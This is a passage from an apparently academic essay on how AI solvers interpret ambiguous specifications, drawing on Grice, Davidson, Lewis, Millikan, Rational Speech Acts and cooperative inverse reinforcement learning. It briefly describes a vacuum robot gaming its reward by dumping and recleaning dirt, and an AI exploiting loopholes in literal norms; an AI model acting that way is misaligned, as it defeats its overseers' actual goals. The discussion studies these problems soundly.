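In 2019 Rohin Shah made a similar case for AI behavior in general. Learning what people value is hard, partly because values are hard to define and people don't fully know their own. But people learn their society's norms fairly well, so learning norms is evidently possible. Shah suggested that ordinary research would keep improving AI systems' ability to learn what to do, and that avoiding catastrophe depended mainly on their learning what not to do. A system might learn such norms by observation. For instance, if a vase in a busy house is still unbroken, people there probably avoid knocking it over.

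Shah drew on *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), which compared instructions for an AI system to contracts. No contract covers everything, and culture and law fill the gaps with implied terms. A cleaner whose contract doesn't mention vases still knows not to smash them. The word "nonempty" in the maximum theorem is an implied term in much the same sense.

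Shah suggested that following norms might be easier than learning human values in full, but did not argue that it was easier than other approaches to safety. Following norms is also hard to express as an optimization problem, and therefore hard to combine with current AI methods. If the norms never changed, a capable system with a goal would very likely find a harmful plan that they failed to forbid. Powerful AI might also change the world so fast that the norms would have to change quickly too. Hadfield (2025) likewise argued in *Alignment is social* that AI systems should adapt as a society's norms change, and that a fixed document such as a constitution isn't enough.

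The worry about speed is less serious for mathematical language, which changes slowly. But many mathematicians in the 1740s counted 1 as a prime, so a solver reading their conjectures needs the conventions of that time. The norms Shah had in mind mostly forbid things and leave people free to choose among the rest, whereas a solver has to settle on a task. Non-triviality, like those norms, excludes some readings without selecting one, so the procedure also needs a ranking by usage.

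### When a field has more than one convention

One objection is that fields often have several conventions at once, as with the median and the natural numbers, which some mathematicians start at 0 and others at 1. The census of guidance files found that projects disagree about whether and how to credit AI for its contributions. If 55% of practitioners mean one thing and 45% another, a solver that always follows the majority will often be wrong, and always about the same minority.

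A solver can use the definition of faithfulness to detect a split between readings, and then report it. Suppose that, after grouping, the readings of a sentence have probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The best candidate is then only 0.45-faithful. If the solver's standard is ε = 0.1, no candidate meets it, and the solver should report the two most probable readings. It can do this without knowing anything about the author. Often it can also cover both readings, for example by proving the theorem under both definitions or supplying two versions of the function.

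Existing systems do some of this. Naturalize makes no suggestion where it finds no consensus, and RepoNorm marks unresolved conflicts for the project's maintainers to decide. Many apparent splits disappear once the solver identifies the relevant community. For example, a project that mixes two styles may use only one in the part a programmer wants extended.

Coding agents already prefer nearby precedent, but they don't reliably report conflicts. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a feature to a small web application whose existing code represented identifiers as either numbers or strings. In one set of 45 runs, the code for tasks used numbers while some or all of the code for projects used strings. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, discussed the inconsistency in 22 of the transcripts, and every time it followed the task code.

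That was a reasonable choice, since the new feature concerned tasks. Other results were harder to justify. When the task code itself mixed conventions, moving two string examples to different files changed how often another agent, which used GPT-6 Sol, chose strings, from none of 15 runs to all 15. The number of examples was the same, so the agent was not just counting how often each convention appeared. A solver that ranks readings by usage would have to count more carefully to distinguish a real consensus from an accident of which files it relied on.

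A written rule settled the matter in 59 of 60 runs, even when all the existing code did the opposite. Reporting a split is therefore most useful when someone is available to write the rule. Erdős died in 1996, so a solver that finds two plausible readings of one of his problems, and no convention to choose between them, can only answer both and label each answer.

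## The case for modeling the author

When a solver answers two readings of one of Erdős's problems, it treats the readings as equally good. But Erdős presumably had only one in mind, so one answer addresses a question he didn't ask. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, what people mean by their words depends on what they intend, and conventions matter mainly because they help others recognize that intention.

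### Grice on what a speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a version of this view in 1957. The University of Washington's *Grice on Meaning* explains the account in three stages. First, to mean something, a speaker must intend an audience to believe it. Second, the speaker must intend the audience to recognize that intention. A programmer who secretly leaves an error log open on a colleague's screen may intend the colleague to conclude that a server is failing, but hasn't told the colleague anything. Third, the belief must come about through the audience's recognition of the intention. This excludes the case where the programmer holds up the log openly, because the colleague would believe what the log shows whatever the programmer intended. In Grice's summary, the speaker has an "intention of inducing a belief by means of the recognition of this intention".

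Someone who writes a specification wants to prompt an action more than a belief, but the structure of the intention is similar. The author intends the reader to write a certain program, and to do so because the reader recognizes that the author wants it.

Grice distinguished what a sentence means, what a speaker says by uttering it, and what the speaker means by it, as Neale explains in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*. For example, "validate the input and save it" doesn't state an order, but the programmer who wrote it meant that validation should come first, so a program that saved the input first would be wrong.

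The account also separates what authors mean from what they merely want. Speakers cannot intend an audience to recognize something they believe it has no way of recognizing. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty says "glory" and claims to mean "a nice knockdown argument", but he knows that Alice cannot understand the word that way, so he hasn't meant it. The author who asked for `median(xs)` wanted the lower of two middle prices. If the request comes with the code that looks up the product, the author can expect a reader to notice that the result must be in the list. If the request comes alone, the author still wants the lower value but, by Grice's standard, has not meant it.

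### Davidson and Mrs. Malaprop

Grice's distinctions leave open whether conventions at least fix the literal meaning of a speaker's words. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) that they don't. The title comes from Mrs. Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who confuses words that sound alike. Listeners understand that she means "a nice arrangement of epithets" because the standard meaning would be absurd and the sound of her words leads them to the right ones.

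Davidson used the term "first meaning" for what a speaker intends an audience to grasp first, before any metaphor or irony. He considered three plausible principles about first meanings: they are systematic, so people can work out the meaning of new sentences from familiar parts; speaker and hearer share them; and they follow conventions that both learned before the conversation. Malapropisms fit the first two principles, at least on a loose interpretation, but contradict the third, because Mrs. Malaprop's audience grasps her first meaning even though no convention assigns it to her words.

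To describe how this happens, Davidson distinguished two "theories", meaning descriptions of how a hearer interprets a speaker. The prior theory describes how the hearer is ready to interpret the speaker before the speaker says anything. The passing theory describes how the hearer actually interprets a particular utterance. For a hearer new to Mrs. Malaprop, "epitaphs" means epitaphs in the prior theory and epithets in the passing theory.

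Speaker and hearer need to share only the passing theory, which nobody learns in advance because it may apply to a single remark. People do learn their prior theories in advance, but these often differ. Davidson concluded that nothing is both learned beforehand and shared in the way that conventions are supposed to be. If a language is what many philosophers and linguists take it to be, he wrote, "there is no such thing as a language". He also thought that people get from a prior theory to a passing one without strict rules, by "wit, luck, and wisdom" and rules of thumb about how others tend to misspeak.

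Specifications contain malapropisms too. Suppose a programmer asks for a list in "descending" order and gives 1, 2, 3 as the expected output. A solver that followed only the convention would return 3, 2, 1. The expected output is evidence that this programmer meant "ascending" on this occasion.

In *The Reality of Language*, Lepore and Ludwig examine separately whether knowing conventional meanings is sufficient for understanding someone and whether it is necessary. Malapropisms show that it isn't sufficient. Lepore and Ludwig add that even a listener who takes words in their standard sense needs some reason to think the speaker is using them that way. A solver likewise needs some reason to think the author follows the conventions in F, because the distribution P(m | s, F) is a good guide only if the author does.

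Conventions also allow several readings of an ambiguous sentence, as with the request to remove duplicates, but don't determine which one is meant. In *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, Harris lists four phenomena that challenge attempts to explain communication by convention, including ambiguity and communication by wholly unconventional means, such as an improvised gesture.

Lepore and Ludwig argue that communication does not, in principle, require conventions. They imagine two gods who each know exactly how the other is disposed to use words, and who could therefore talk without relying on any established usage.

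### Dummett's reply

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* discusses an alternative, held by some philosophers, that explains meaning by social norms instead of the speaker's intentions. Michael Dummett, who debated Davidson for two decades, gave the shared language priority over any individual's version of it. He accepted that people understand malapropisms, but could not see how this showed that there are no languages. In 1994 he conceded that sharing a language learned in advance is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication, but he denied that this makes a common language unimportant for explaining how people communicate.

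Lepore and Ludwig develop this into a more precise reply. Because people aren't omniscient, they can learn how a stranger uses words only by watching the stranger for some time or by placing the stranger in a community whose usage they know. Even linguists who decipher an unfamiliar language do it by discovering the regularities its speakers follow. Shared conventions therefore supply the default interpretation, and any departure from it needs a justification. Davidson had granted much of this, writing that when we order a cup of coffee from someone we know nothing about, we can do little better than assume that they will take our words in the standard way.

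Like a human reader, a solver has no direct access to an author's dispositions, so it has to start from the field's shared conventions and correct the result by modeling the author's intentions. Davidson's argument establishes that a solver restricted to the conventions will sometimes misread people, but not how often, because that depends on how authors in the field write.

His examples also depend less on knowing the individual speaker than they seem to. To understand Mrs. Malaprop's remark about epitaphs, an audience needs to know which words sound alike and what a sensible person might be trying to say, but nothing about her past. That is more than a dictionary provides, but it is knowledge of a generic author.

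### Pragmatic inference as an algorithm

Davidson doubted that anyone could reduce the step from prior to passing theory to rules. The Rational Speech Acts model does this for simple cases. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) applies it to people who describe a program by giving examples. In one case, a user wants a regular expression (regex), a pattern that matches certain strings of characters, and gives the example 123-7890. A pattern that matches every string would literally fit this example but be useless. The user more likely wants three digits, a hyphen and four digits, because 123-7890 would be an odd example to give for a pattern that matches everything.

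Their worked example has four regexes:

- `0{1}` matches a single 0.
- `0+1{1}` matches one or more 0s followed by exactly one 1.
- `0{2}1+` matches exactly two 0s followed by one or more 1s.
- `0+1*` matches one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s, including none.

The user can give the string 01, 0, 001 or 00. Suppose the user wants `0+1{1}` and gives 01. That string also matches `0+1*`, so the solver has to choose between the two patterns.

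The calculation begins with a literal listener, L₀, who rules out programs that don't fit the example and otherwise has no preference beyond a prior P(w):

L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) M[u, w].

Here w is a program, u is an example, and M[u, w] is 1 if the program matches the example and 0 if it doesn't. All four programs are equally likely at first, so given the example 01, the literal listener assigns a probability of 0.5 each to `0+1{1}` and `0+1*`.

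Next comes an informative speaker, S₁, who has a program in mind and favors examples that would lead the literal listener to it:

S₁(u | w) = L₀(w | u) / Σᵤ′ L₀(w | u′).

The sum runs over all the examples the speaker could have given, so the speaker's probabilities for each program add up to 1. The numbers for the two programs that fit 01 are as follows.

| Example | L₀ for `0+1{1}` | L₀ for `0+1*` | S₁ for `0+1{1}` | S₁ for `0+1*` |
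|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 001 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.43 |

A speaker who wanted `0+1*` would most often give 00, because no other program matches that string. They would give 01 only 21% of the time, compared with 60% for a speaker who wanted `0+1{1}`.

Finally, a pragmatic listener, L₁, works backward from the example to the program that best explains why the speaker chose it:

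L₁(w | u) = S₁(u | w) / Σ_w′ S₁(u | w′).

For the string 01, this gives `0+1{1}` a probability of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.21), or 0.74, and `0+1*` a probability of 0.26. The string and the list of programs it matches haven't changed, so the extra information comes entirely from the examples the user could have given but didn't.

The approach also works with real people. In a study with eight participants, Pu and colleagues used a faster version that distills the inference into a fixed ranking of programs. It found the intended regex 94% of the time, compared with 66% for a literal synthesizer.

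This pragmatic inference requires no information about a particular user. The calculation depends only on which strings match which programs, and the speaker S₁ is a generic author who chooses examples helpfully.

Information about one author could change the result. Suppose a user's earlier requests show that they never think of strings without a 1. If they wanted `0+1*`, they would choose between 01 and 001, and would give 01 with probability 0.6, the same as for `0+1{1}`. The pragmatic listener would then assign each program a probability of 0.5 again. The generic calculation treats the absence of 00 as evidence against `0+1*`, but this user would omit 00 whichever program they wanted. A solver with this information would ask for another example instead of writing the program that looked 74% likely.

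### Inferring an objective that only one person knows

In the regex example, the user knows which program they want and only has to convey it. Many authors know what they want to achieve but state it badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, 2016) proposes a framework for AI assistants that starts from this problem. One of its examples is a vacuum robot that receives a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again and again.

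Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning tries to avoid such errors by inferring a person's goals from their behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with it. A robot that watched someone in the morning and adopted their goals might try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as if no one were learning from them, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

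Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward,

R(s, a^H, a^R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a^H and a^R are their actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Both know how likely each θ is at the start, but only the human observes the actual one. The robot updates its beliefs about θ from what the human does, and it succeeds only to the extent that the human gets what they want. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, this gives the human a reason to behave informatively and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone having to program those aims separately.

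Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who thought only about their own turn would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot, assuming the human was acting this way, would conclude that they preferred staples by an unknown and probably larger margin. It would make 90 staples, worth 45.9.

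If the human makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1, a loss of 0.02. The human accepts this small immediate loss to signal that they value the two about equally. The robot interprets the choice as that signal and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The pair does best if the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The reasoning resembles Rational Speech Acts, but the evidence and the aim are broader. The robot can learn from any action, including a correction, and it tries to advance the person's objective whether or not they have put it into words. That objective can go beyond what the person means in Grice's sense. In programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero*. For the median request, the tests would include one for a list with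 an even number of prices, even if the author never wrote it.

Laidlaw and colleagues applied the framework to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. In simulations, a model of a human player working alone completed about 71% of a house with 200 block placements and removals. When the assistant helped, they completed about 80%, and the simulated player made only 158 placements and removals. Real players also did less work with the assistant and rated it almost as helpful as an expert human.

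The assistant could give some help while knowing little about the player's plan. Every house has a foundation, so once the player had outlined one, the assistant could dig it out. Decorations, however, depended on the particular house. In one case, the assistant built the walls too tall, the player removed a single block, and the assistant worked out the intended height and removed the other extra blocks. It could not have learned that height from conventions about houses. The same division probably holds for code, where it is hard to infer one user's unusual requirement from the standard structure of a program.

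A solver that starts with a strong belief about what people usually want can be hard to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Call them A and B. At one point, a person building A has to add a block at the side, while a person building B could add one at the side or on top. A literal robot assumes that someone who wants B would choose between the two at random. If its initial probability for A is b, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

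2b / (1 + b).

When b is 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and completes it. Whenever b is below 1/3, no move by the person will get the robot to build A.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so it takes the block at the side as a sign that the person wants A, however unlikely A seemed at first. Lazarski and Fisac conclude that pragmatic interpretation gives people more control over the outcome. However, Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found literal interpretation more robust when a robot has the wrong model of the person. The starting belief in B is like a strong default for a solver that relies on convention. An author with an unusual need can overcome that default only if the solver treats the author's choices as informative.

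The framework requires a human model because the solver has to predict how someone with a given objective would behave. That model is often generic, even though the objective θ belongs to one person. Finding the best strategy can also take a lot of computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for when a human and an assistant interact repeatedly, which is closer to a programmer's daily work with one assistant than to a single request from a stranger.

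### Authors who haven't decided

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human knows θ and that θ stays the same. But real authors may have no settled intention on the point at issue. If the person who asked for the median never thought about lists of even length, they had no particular middle value in mind for a solver to infer.

One reply is that an author's intentions often serve further intentions. Davidson imagines the philosopher Diogenes telling Alexander the Great to stop blocking the sun. Diogenes intends Alexander to understand the words so that he will move, and wants him to move so that posterity will have a good anecdote. The median author likewise asks for a function to find a middle price, and wants that price to look up a product. They have no specific intention about even-length lists, but their purpose of looking up a product determines how the function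 should handle them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the robot's target as what people want internally but cannot perfectly explain. A solver can look for such a purpose without assuming that the author has considered every case.

Sometimes the purpose doesn't settle the question either. If the median is for a summary chart, the author may not care whether it is 3 or 4, and the solver can safely follow the convention. In other cases the author would care but hasn't decided. If the solver asks, the author forms an intention in order to answer, rather than reporting one they already had. If the solver predicts the answer instead, it needs the kind of human model that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

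### Authors who are mistaken

An author can also have a definite intention that rests on an error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. A solver that deferred to stated intentions would have granted it too.

Modeling an author doesn't require such deference. In the cooperative game, a person's actions and instructions are evidence about their objective, and the robot earns its reward by advancing that objective. Suppose an author asks for "the average of the two middle prices, so that the result is always a price in the list". Averaging doesn't guarantee this. The solver can instead return the lower middle price, which is always in the list, and tell the author about the change.

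It helps to distinguish what the words mean from what the author has in mind. Davidson discusses an example in which Jones says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a man who, unknown to Jones, is innocent. "Smith's murderer" still refers to whoever killed Smith, but Jones is talking about someone else. A listener who understood only the words would think Jones meant the real killer, and one who simply adopted Jones's beliefs would accuse an innocent man. A good listener understands whom Jones means and corrects the mistake.

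A mathematician who makes a false conjecture usually means exactly what they wrote, and the most useful response is a counterexample, like the one Aletheia found for Erdős's problem 397. If a solver replaced the conjecture with a similar true statement, the author would not learn the most important thing, that the conjecture is false. In problem 728, by contrast, the wording did not express the intended question, so repairing it was the right response. A false conjecture and a badly worded one can look the same, so to tell them apart a solver may need evidence about the author, such as an earlier paper that includes the missing condition.

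## Whether knowing conventions already means modeling people

Conventions and authors may not be separate sources of evidence. Conventions exist only because people follow them, and on one influential account, people follow them because of what they expect of one another. If knowing a convention means knowing those expectations, a solver that uses conventions to interpret a text already has a human model, and ignoring the author adds little safety.

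### Lewis on mutual expectations

For about a decade, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, cut off every local call after three minutes. The two people usually wanted to keep talking, but if both redialed they got a busy signal, and if both waited they weren't reconnected. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used this example from his hometown to illustrate a coordination problem, in which people do well if their actions fit together and more than one combination of actions fits. A rule that the other person should redial would have worked almost as well.

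The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's full definition. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if, every time the situation arises:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
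- everyone would prefer that all conform to some incompatible alternative, R′, if at least all but one conformed to that instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The averaging convention for medians fits reasonably well. Authors and programmers want the program to match the request, they expect each other to average the two middle values, and they would switch to using the lower one if everyone else did.

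Lewis also described how people can arrive at such expectations by working through each other's reasoning. To predict your choice, I may have to reproduce your attempt to reproduce my reasoning, and so on, because your choice depends on what you expect of me. Lewis thought people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth level. Even two levels would be a human model of the kind that worries Kumar and Garrabrant.

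However, Lewis's definition is about what must be true of the people who have a convention. An outsider can use the convention without representing all of it. Coins have value only because people expect others to accept them, yet a vending machine can sort coins. Lewis points out that a driver who has seen many cars on the right side of American roads can learn the rule without remembering any particular car. The driver goes on to infer what other drivers believe and expect, but a machine could stop after learning the rule.

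Game theorists have studied learners that track only what others do. In a model called fictitious play, each player counts how often others have chosen each action and picks the best response to those frequencies. The player knows nothing about the others' preferences or rationality and does not reason about their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 2018 experiment in which people playing simple signaling games behaved much as predicted by a model that assumes very little reasoning. So conventions can arise, at least in some settings, among players who hardly reason about one another.

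The economist Robert Sugden objects that counting is not enough, because past behavior fits many different patterns. Suppose Ann calls Ben, the line goes dead, and Ann calls back. The next day Ben calls Ann and the line goes dead again. Following precedent could mean that Ann calls back because she did last time, or that Ben does because he made the original call. Lewis recognized this problem but thought precedents work in practice because people mostly notice the same similarities and ignore the rest. Sugden argues that models based on counting rely on this shared sense of similarity without explaining it.

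A solver faces the same difficulty whenever a request goes slightly beyond the examples it learned from. Suppose it has seen thousands of programs that average the two middle numbers, and someone asks for the median of four shirt sizes: S, M, L and XL. It can't decide by counting past cases whether to return M, return L or refuse. It has to extend the convention in a way practitioners would find natural.

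Sharing people's sense of similarity is different from representing it. Ann and Ben can both find it natural for the original caller to redial without having a theory of why. But a solver that shares people's sense of what is natural can predict their judgments from its own, which is close to what Lewis meant by reproducing another person's reasoning. Predicting which errors a tired reviewer will miss, however, also requires knowledge of attention and patience.

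### Millikan on precedent

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Language Conventions Made Simple*, defines a convention as a pattern that people reproduce partly because of precedent, and not just because it works better than the alternatives. Her definition doesn't mention expectations. Reproducing a pattern means copying it in such a way that if the earlier instance had been different, the later one would have been too. Eating with chopsticks or with a fork is a convention, but children who learn from their parents to loosen a stuck jar lid in hot water are not following one, because they copy the method for its results.

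Epstein (2006), in *Review of Ruth Millikan, Language*, explains that on Millikan's account, participants in a convention need no particular beliefs about what they are doing, and most people needn't even conform to it. A society of unthinking conformists could have conventions. If Millikan is right, a solver needs to represent only the pattern, the situations in which it occurs and perhaps its history. Systems that infer a project's coding rules from its source code already do roughly this.

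Epstein doubts that the definition is adequate. Suppose someone cleans floors with ammonia because other people do, and believes those people chose it after much experimenting. This person relies on precedent, but only as evidence that ammonia works best, so the practice doesn't seem conventional. Programmers often copy code for the same reason. A solver with only the pattern to go on couldn't distinguish a harmless habit from a precaution against a forgotten bug, and might drop the precaution when an author asked for simpler code.

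Millikan extends the account to speech. According to *Conventions and belief-desire psychology*, she holds that listeners normally turn words directly into beliefs and consider the speaker's intentions only when something interrupts the conversation. The essay's objection is that people must first learn their conventions, and that young children who learn by imitation appear to do so by recognizing that an adult is trying to show them something. Human learners may therefore need to recognize intentions even if fluent adults mostly don't. This is weaker evidence about machines, which can learn from far more examples than any child and have no teacher whose gestures they need to interpret.

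Precedent can also explain the habits of a single person. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that people have conventions with themselves, which coordinate what they do at different times. In one example, a forgetful man writes "CER" on his shopping lists for cereal. He could use another abbreviation, as long as he will understand it later. The argument applies to Lewis's account as well as Millikan's, although a critic can insist that conventions belong to groups by definition.

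An author who always calls `median_low` has a personal convention. A solver can learn it from old code, just as it learns a field's conventions, without modeling the author's beliefs. Personal conventions tend to be less stable than a field's, since only one person has to change their mind.

### The spirit of a rule

One participant in an online discussion of AI safety argued that the distinction between norms and values fails for a different reason. An AI system that took norms literally would behave like someone exploiting loopholes. Norms are useful because people understand how to follow their spirit, and working out that spirit takes essentially the same computations as learning human values. The participant added that our rules assume human habits and limitations, and would probably fail in a society of octopuses.

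Another participant replied that a system could consider several formal interpretations of a norm and remain uncertain about which terms it leaves out. The system could learn a particular role's restrictions from how people behave and judge one another, which would be much easier than learning what everybody values.

The objection that knowing conventions already means modeling people is strong for rules about conduct. A cleaner who follows the spirit of "keep the office tidy" has to know which piles of paper matter to someone. The objection is weaker for mathematical terms. A solver that adds "nonempty" to the theorem about continuous functions has to rely on two facts: the theorem is false without the word, and mathematicians don't usually assert false theorems on purpose. Using these facts doesn't require much information about what people want in general.

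The claim about computations can also be tested. In the Rational Speech Acts model, a solver interprets an example by inferring why a helpful user would have chosen it, which is a simple form of reading for the spirit of a request. Pu and colleagues showed that a solver can sometimes get the same answers without making that inference.

### Replacing the generic author with a list

Their theorem concerns a user who gives one example, such as the string 01, to a solver that must find the intended program. Suppose that all programs are equally likely at first, and let n(u) be the number of programs that match the example u. The literal listener L₀ gives each of them a probability of 1/n(u). Now add up these probabilities for one program w over all the examples a user could give:

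C(w) = Σᵤ L₀(w | u).

This is the column sum of w, because it adds up a column in a table with examples as rows and programs as columns. A helpful user who wants w chooses a matching example u with probability

S₁(u | w) = L₀(w | u) / C(w) = 1 / (n(u) C(w)).

The pragmatic listener L₁ assigns probabilities in proportion to S₁. For any two programs w and w′ that both match u, the factor n(u) therefore cancels:

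L₁(w | u) / L₁(w′ | u) = C(w′) / C(w).

The right-hand side doesn't contain u. The solver should rank the matching programs by their column sums, smallest first, whatever example the user gives. This completes the proof.

For the four regexes in the earlier example, the ranking is as follows.

| Rank | Regex | Column sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0{2}1+` | 1/3 |
| 2 | `0{1}` | 1/2 |
| 3 | `0+1{1}` | 5/6 |
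| 4 | `0+1*` | 7/3 |

Given 01, the solver discards the first two, which don't match, and returns `0+1{1}`, the same answer as the full calculation. The ranking puts `0+1*` last because it matches every example, much as the non-triviality norm counts against a reading that makes a problem too easy.

The theorem also holds if the user reasons about how the solver will reason about the user, and so on to any depth. Each further step only multiplies whole rows and columns by constants, so there is still one ranking for all examples. Unequal starting probabilities have the same effect, so the theorem covers them too. Pu and colleagues checked the result on 10,000 randomly generated tables, with 100 listeners in each chain, and found a single ranking every time.

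The proof requires that each example either match a program or not. But words often fit a meaning only partly, and the degree of fit would stay in the ratio, so the best order could depend on the wording. The result therefore applies more directly to examples and tests than to requests in English.

Even so, the solver is a clear counterexample to the view that interpreting someone charitably always requires a model of that person. The finished solver finds the programs that match the user's examples and picks the one ranked highest on a list. It contains no model of the user, and the ranking alone cannot predict which example someone will give next. Building the list involved a model of a helpful user but required no data about people. Pu and colleagues compare the ranking to a convention and suggest that people too may rely on preferences derived from earlier reasoning.

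### Why several examples cause trouble

A single ranking may not exist when there is more than one example. Here is an invented case with four programs (p, q, r and s) and four examples.

| Example | Programs it matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, q, r |
| 2 | p, q, s |
| 3 | p, r |
| 4 | q, s |

Suppose the user never repeats an example and gives example 1, then example 2. Only p and q match both. Example 1 had already ruled out s, so a user who wanted q could have given example 4 next, which would have left q as the only possibility. The user gave example 2 instead, which is evidence for p, and the calculation gives p a probability of 60%.

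If the user gives 2 and then 1, the solver should instead favor q, with a probability of 60%. Example 2 rules out r, so a user who wanted p could then have singled it out with example 3. The solver has seen the same two examples in both cases, but a fixed list can't rank p above q in one case and below it in the other. Pu and colleagues call such a reversal a cycle. It arises because every example rules out some programs, which changes how informative the remaining examples are.

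A list can still be a good approximation. The researchers simulated conversations between a helpful user and a pragmatic solver, and recorded how the solver ranked the programs at each step. They then took a random list and swapped pairs of programs that were in the wrong order until the rate of swapping stabilized. As an alternative, they trained a small neural network to give each program a fixed score.

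The study with eight participants used the swapped list as its fixed ranking. It covered 3,500 regexes, too many to run the full calculation during a conversation. Each participant tried to convey four regexes to two "robots", one literal and one using the list, without knowing which was which. After each example, they saw the robot's best guess and could choose the next example accordingly. The robot using the list succeeded 93.75% of the time, compared with 65.63% for the literal one, and participants needed fewer examples with it. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own institution, but the difference in success was large.

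The researchers also replayed examples that people had given in two earlier studies, one using 17,976 programs that draw patterns on a grid and the other using 350 regexes. These sets were small enough that the researchers could compare the lists with the full calculation. The table shows how often each method found the intended program.

| Replayed examples | Literal | Swapped list | Neural score | Full calculation |
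|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, first given to a literal solver | 63.78% | 71.65% | 78.34% | 74.80% |
| Grid patterns, first given to a pragmatic solver | 15.46% | 49.82% | 86.94% | 91.75% |
| Regexes, first given to a literal solver | 28.33% | 81.67% | 35.00% | 88.33% |
| Regexes, first given to a pragmatic solver | 13.33% | 68.33% | 28.33% | 81.67% |

For each kind of program, one of the two rankings came fairly close to the full calculation, and both ran more than 100 times faster. The neural score was the better of the two for grid patterns but did badly on regexes, so a developer would have to find out which method suits a new task. The replays also understate what a live user could achieve, because recorded users can't adjust their next example to a solver's mistakes.

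### What one author adds to the field

A fixed list treats all authors alike. The hierarchical model of Hawkins and colleagues describes what a solver gains by telling authors apart. It has community-wide meanings, Θ, and partner-specific meanings, φₖ. Θ includes both what people typically mean and how much they vary. For example, a doctor can expect almost any patient to understand "dog", but should be much less sure about "sclerotic aorta".

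*Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to learn from a series of partners. A learner can pool everything, treating all partners as one person. It can pool nothing and start again with each new partner. Or it can pool partially, so that what it learns about one partner somewhat changes its expectations of the next.

In one simulation, a listener had to learn which of two objects a word referred to, and met a new partner every four trials. The listener that partially pooled what it learned across partners started at 50% accuracy and improved quickly with its first partner. With the second, it fell back almost to where it had started, since the first partner's usage might have been peculiar to that person. It began with the fourth partner at about 75%, because several people had now used the word in the same way.

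People behaved similarly when researchers put 92 participants into groups of four and had each participant describe abstract shapes to every other member in turn. Pairs developed their own labels, but participants gradually carried labels over to new partners, and the groups moved toward a common vocabulary.

The median request shows how much such evidence can be worth. Suppose that programmers in some field want the lower median 10% of the time, and that this author has used it in all three earlier programs where the choice arose. Let the author's personal rate of using it have a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Under a Beta(α, β) prior, the expected rate starts at α / (α + β). After k lower medians in n uses, it is

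(α + k) / (α + β + n).

Beta(1, 9) and Beta(0.1, 0.9) both have a mean of 0.1, but they describe different fields. With Beta(1, 9), authors are fairly similar, and most of them occasionally use the lower median. After an author uses it three times, the expected rate is 4/13, or about 0.31, so the solver should still average. With Beta(0.1, 0.9), most authors nearly always average and a few nearly always use the lower median. The same three uses raise the expected rate to 3.1/4, or 0.775, so the solver should switch.

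In the first field, an author would have to use the lower median nine times in a row before it became the better guess, while in the second, once is enough. Evidence about one author is more useful when authors differ more from one another. A solver given only the average rate of 10% couldn't tell these fields apart, so even deciding whether to look at an author's history requires information about how much authors in the field vary.

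This calculation is only a tally, so it doesn't require knowing why the author chose the lower median. But it assumes that the new case is like the old ones. If all three earlier programs looked up products and the new one summarizes exam scores, the tally could mislead the solver, and knowing each program's purpose would help more than a fourth observation.

### Whether language models learn about authors anyway

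A language model learns conventions by predicting text from many people, and the median example suggests that it will learn about authors too. In the second field, a model that ignored the author would still give the lower median a 10% chance on the fourth use, when the correct figure is 77.5%. Its average training loss on that choice would be about 2.6 bits, compared with 0.8 bits for a model that tracked the author. Training therefore favors tracking the author wherever authors differ and the earlier part of a document shows which kind of author wrote it.

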